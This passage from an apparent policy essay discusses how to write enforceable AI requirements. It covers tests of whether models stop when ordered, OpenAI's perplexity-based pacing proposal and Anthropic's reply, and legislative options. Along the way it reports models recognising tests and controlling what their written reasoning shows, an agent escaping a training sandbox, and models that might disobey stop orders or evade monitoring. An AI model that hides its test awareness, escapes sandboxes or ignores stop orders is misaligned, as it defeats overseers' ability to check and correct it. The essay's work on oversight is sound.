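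The written remarks also understate the problem. Iyer cites figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card and from Britain's AI Security Institute. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while the model's success at identifying a test when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. GPT-6 Astra could control what appeared in its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for GPT-5.5. An inspector who finds no mention of a test in the reasoning can't conclude that the model believed the situation was real.

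A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour, and for many ordinary failures, such as coding errors, recognition probably makes little difference. It matters most for behaviour that a model might show only when unobserved, which could include disobeying a stop order.

A drafter can require testers to build tests from records of real use, because models more often recognise artificial situations as tests. The requirement can also make testers report the share of trials in which the model recognised the test, and count only the rest. If a model recognised the test in 33.8% of 30,000 trials and never failed, the remaining 19,860 trials would support an upper bound of about 1 in 6,600 on its failure rate. This corrects only for recognition that the tester can detect.

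Real use can also provide evidence that a model stops when ordered to. Each stop order can leave a record of when it arrived and when the model took its last action. A developer with a million recorded orders and no failures could claim a failure rate below about 3 in a million for ordinary orders. The records would have to be stored where the model can't edit them. They would also include few of the rare cases that legislators worry about most, so a requirement needs both tests and records.

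### The proposal to pace AI by perplexity

The most prominent attempt in late 2026 to agree on a number came from a company, OpenAI. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers share a measure called perplexity. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

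A language model reads text in tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

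Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious labs fall behind without shared rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent had escaped a training sandbox.

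Of the eight parts, the proposal supplies a measured quantity and the beginnings of an update rule. It binds whichever labs agree to it. According to Constantin, it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that labs keep to it, or what would happen if one didn't. The closest thing to a numerical limit is a forecast in Pachocki's essay that further transformative capabilities will come at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. The gaps are partly deliberate, since Pachocki asked for an industry standard that would specify the first limit and what labs must achieve before exceeding it.

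The test procedure is incomplete too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models predict the same article equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, so the second looks much stronger. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. Labs would also have to use the same text, which the models mustn't have seen in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of such text. He still thinks the measure is highly useful and wants every leading lab to publish its scores.

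Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to using it for a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) summarises in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz found the same pattern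 in OpenAI's figures, which show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Second, Kaplan thinks that a lab could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Third, a limit that covers only pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

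Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to test. It is hard to measure whether a model can evade monitoring, for example, because models can recognise tests.

According to Kaplan's reply, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and many used far fewer. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and Korea use 10^26 as their threshold. Rules that apply only to individual models above it may therefore miss some of the strongest models, even where the developer is covered because of another model.

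Perplexity would work better as a trigger than as a pass mark. A regulator could use it to choose which models to examine, and it would account for more efficient training, which a compute threshold misses. It can't show that a model is safe enough to go on. In Pachocki's plan, going on depends on a milestone in people's ability to monitor AI, such as a replacement for the tools that read a model's written reasoning. Nobody has written a test for when such a replacement works, and the pacing proposal can't function as a requirement until alignment researchers supply one.

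Other proposals measure companies' activity instead of their models' abilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every use of their chips and limit the share that goes to making models more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in the paper's example. Dean and Larsen argue that simple logging wouldn't withstand companies that tried to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Chip-hours are an agreed unit that companies can record automatically, and the AI requirements that have spread had both of these features. The difficult part is deciding which research counts as making models more capable.

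### What to ask legislators for

A duty to test and disclose is the easiest technical requirement to pass now. Breach notification laws spread, and California's SB 53 passed, without anyone deciding what counts as good security or a safe model. A similar law could require every covered developer to run the same test of whether its models stop when told to, and to publish the failure rate. It should avoid two mistakes in New York City's hiring audit rules. Companies shouldn't decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the law should eventually require more than publication, because otherwise a company with a terrible score would still comply.

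Once comparable figures exist, a legislature could set a floor based on the best current practice, as Congress did for air pollution when nobody could say what level was safe. For an industry with fewer than 30 plants, Congress's formula averages the best five. That wouldn't carry over directly to frontier AI, where there may be only about five developers and the average would include them all. If their models failed to stop 1, 2, 4, 10 and 33 times in 10,000, the average would be 10, which four of the five already meet. Averaging the best two would give 1.5, which only one meets. The drafter would also need large samples, because even in 30,000 trials the best model would fail about three times and the second best about six, and luck alone could reverse their order. If every developer's model does badly, the floor would require very little.

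A safe harbour legally protects companies that follow a named specification. It suits a test that researchers trust but don't want to require of everyone. Under California's law on connected devices, for example, a unique password is one way to meet the general duty. A stopping law could similarly set a general duty to keep models under control and accept a published test as one way to show compliance. Companies might stop looking for problems once they pass, even if the test misses some, so the protection should lapse after a fixed period, and a developer should lose it if it knows of failures that the test missed.

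The fourth option is a general duty plus a clause that requires an agency to issue the operational criterion by a set date. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a bill Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 would impose a general duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Without a deadline for the criterion, a vague federal duty could replace more concrete state duties, such as California's incident deadlines. The *LabMD* ruling also suggests that US courts may refuse to enforce an order that only repeats a general duty.

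A statutory deadline isn't enough without a fallback that the agency would be willing to apply. The EU set a deadline for its AI standards, then postponed the duties when the standards were late. The US Congress included a fallback for air toxics, but applying it would have cost so much that the EPA put it off. For a requirement that AI systems stop when told to, the statute could include a modest interim test that takes effect automatically if the agency has set nothing better by the deadline. One such test is 3,000 trials with no failures, which shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

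For a stopping duty in 2027, the best approach is probably a common test with published results, plus a general duty that provides for a minimum standard about three years later. The published results would give the agency the data it needs to set that standard. A safe harbour can wait until somebody has checked the test against records of real use. This order matches the cases where precise limits eventually worked, but it assumes that a few years of failures at the present rate are tolerable. If they aren't, the case is stronger for limiting training or release until the test exists.

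### Where to write the test, and how long it takes

A technical standard adopted by a standards body can carry legal force across the EU, but it's slow to produce. The first AI standard and the first for the Cyber Resilience Act each came about 25 months after the law they support. A researcher who worked on a standard one day a week for 25 months would spend about 108 days on it, or roughly half a working year. She would have to join through a national standards body and would spend most of that time on objections and other people's clauses. Simcoe found that proposals from academics and non-profits took longer than those from companies, which suggests that she should also look for a company to propose the text with her.

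Government institutes can move faster because they don't need consensus among companies. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models, including for whether they recognise tests and how much they can work out without writing down their reasoning. According to Iyer, it found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. An institute's test method has no legal force by itself, but a legislature can name it in a statute, as Ohio did with NIST's security framework.

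A researcher could publish a stopping test with an institute, let developers use it for a year or two, and then take the version that worked to a standards committee. Britain's rule against default passwords developed in similar stages. It began as a government guideline in 2018, became a European standard in 2020 and took effect as law in 2024. The researcher should write the test out in full, including the software, the scoring rules and a draft clause, because governments in a hurry copy finished specifications.

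### Three objections

The first objection to writing a specific test into law is that the science is too young, so the test will still be in force when everyone knows it's wrong. Some precise rules have aged badly. Countries that copied Europe's exhaust test copied its faults and took years to add a road test. But vague wording can last too. California's data breach law said "without unreasonable delay" for 23 years before the state set a number of days. An expiry date helps with both problems, provided that a fallback takes effect when the old rule expires. The risk of being stuck with an outdated test is a good reason to put the test itself in an agency rule or a named document, and to keep only the duty, the deadline and the fallback in the statute.

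Gaming is a more serious problem. Carmakers had to write special software to detect an exhaust test, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) that oversight relies on benchmarks that miss how models "perform for the test", and that governing through inquiry would work better. Inspectors with access to a company's records and staff would find things that a score misses, but they also need something to compare their findings with, or they will be back to arguing about what "appropriate" means. Hidden tests, reports of every attempt and records from real use would all make gaming harder. A model that behaves well whenever it might be observed could still pass, and the requirement should include this warning so that nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

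The last objection is that whoever writes the test will write it to suit themselves. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, which have a reason to keep specifications loose. Outside researchers have interests too, for example in a test that only their own laboratory can run. One remedy is for researchers to propose the quantity and procedure, an agency to set the pass mark, and a third party to do the testing. Drafters should also disclose who pays them. The European Ombudsman's inquiry suggests that outsiders still can't find this out for the EU's AI committee. Capture is less of a worry when the specification is public and any competent laboratory can repeat the test, because the results will show if the test favours one company's model.
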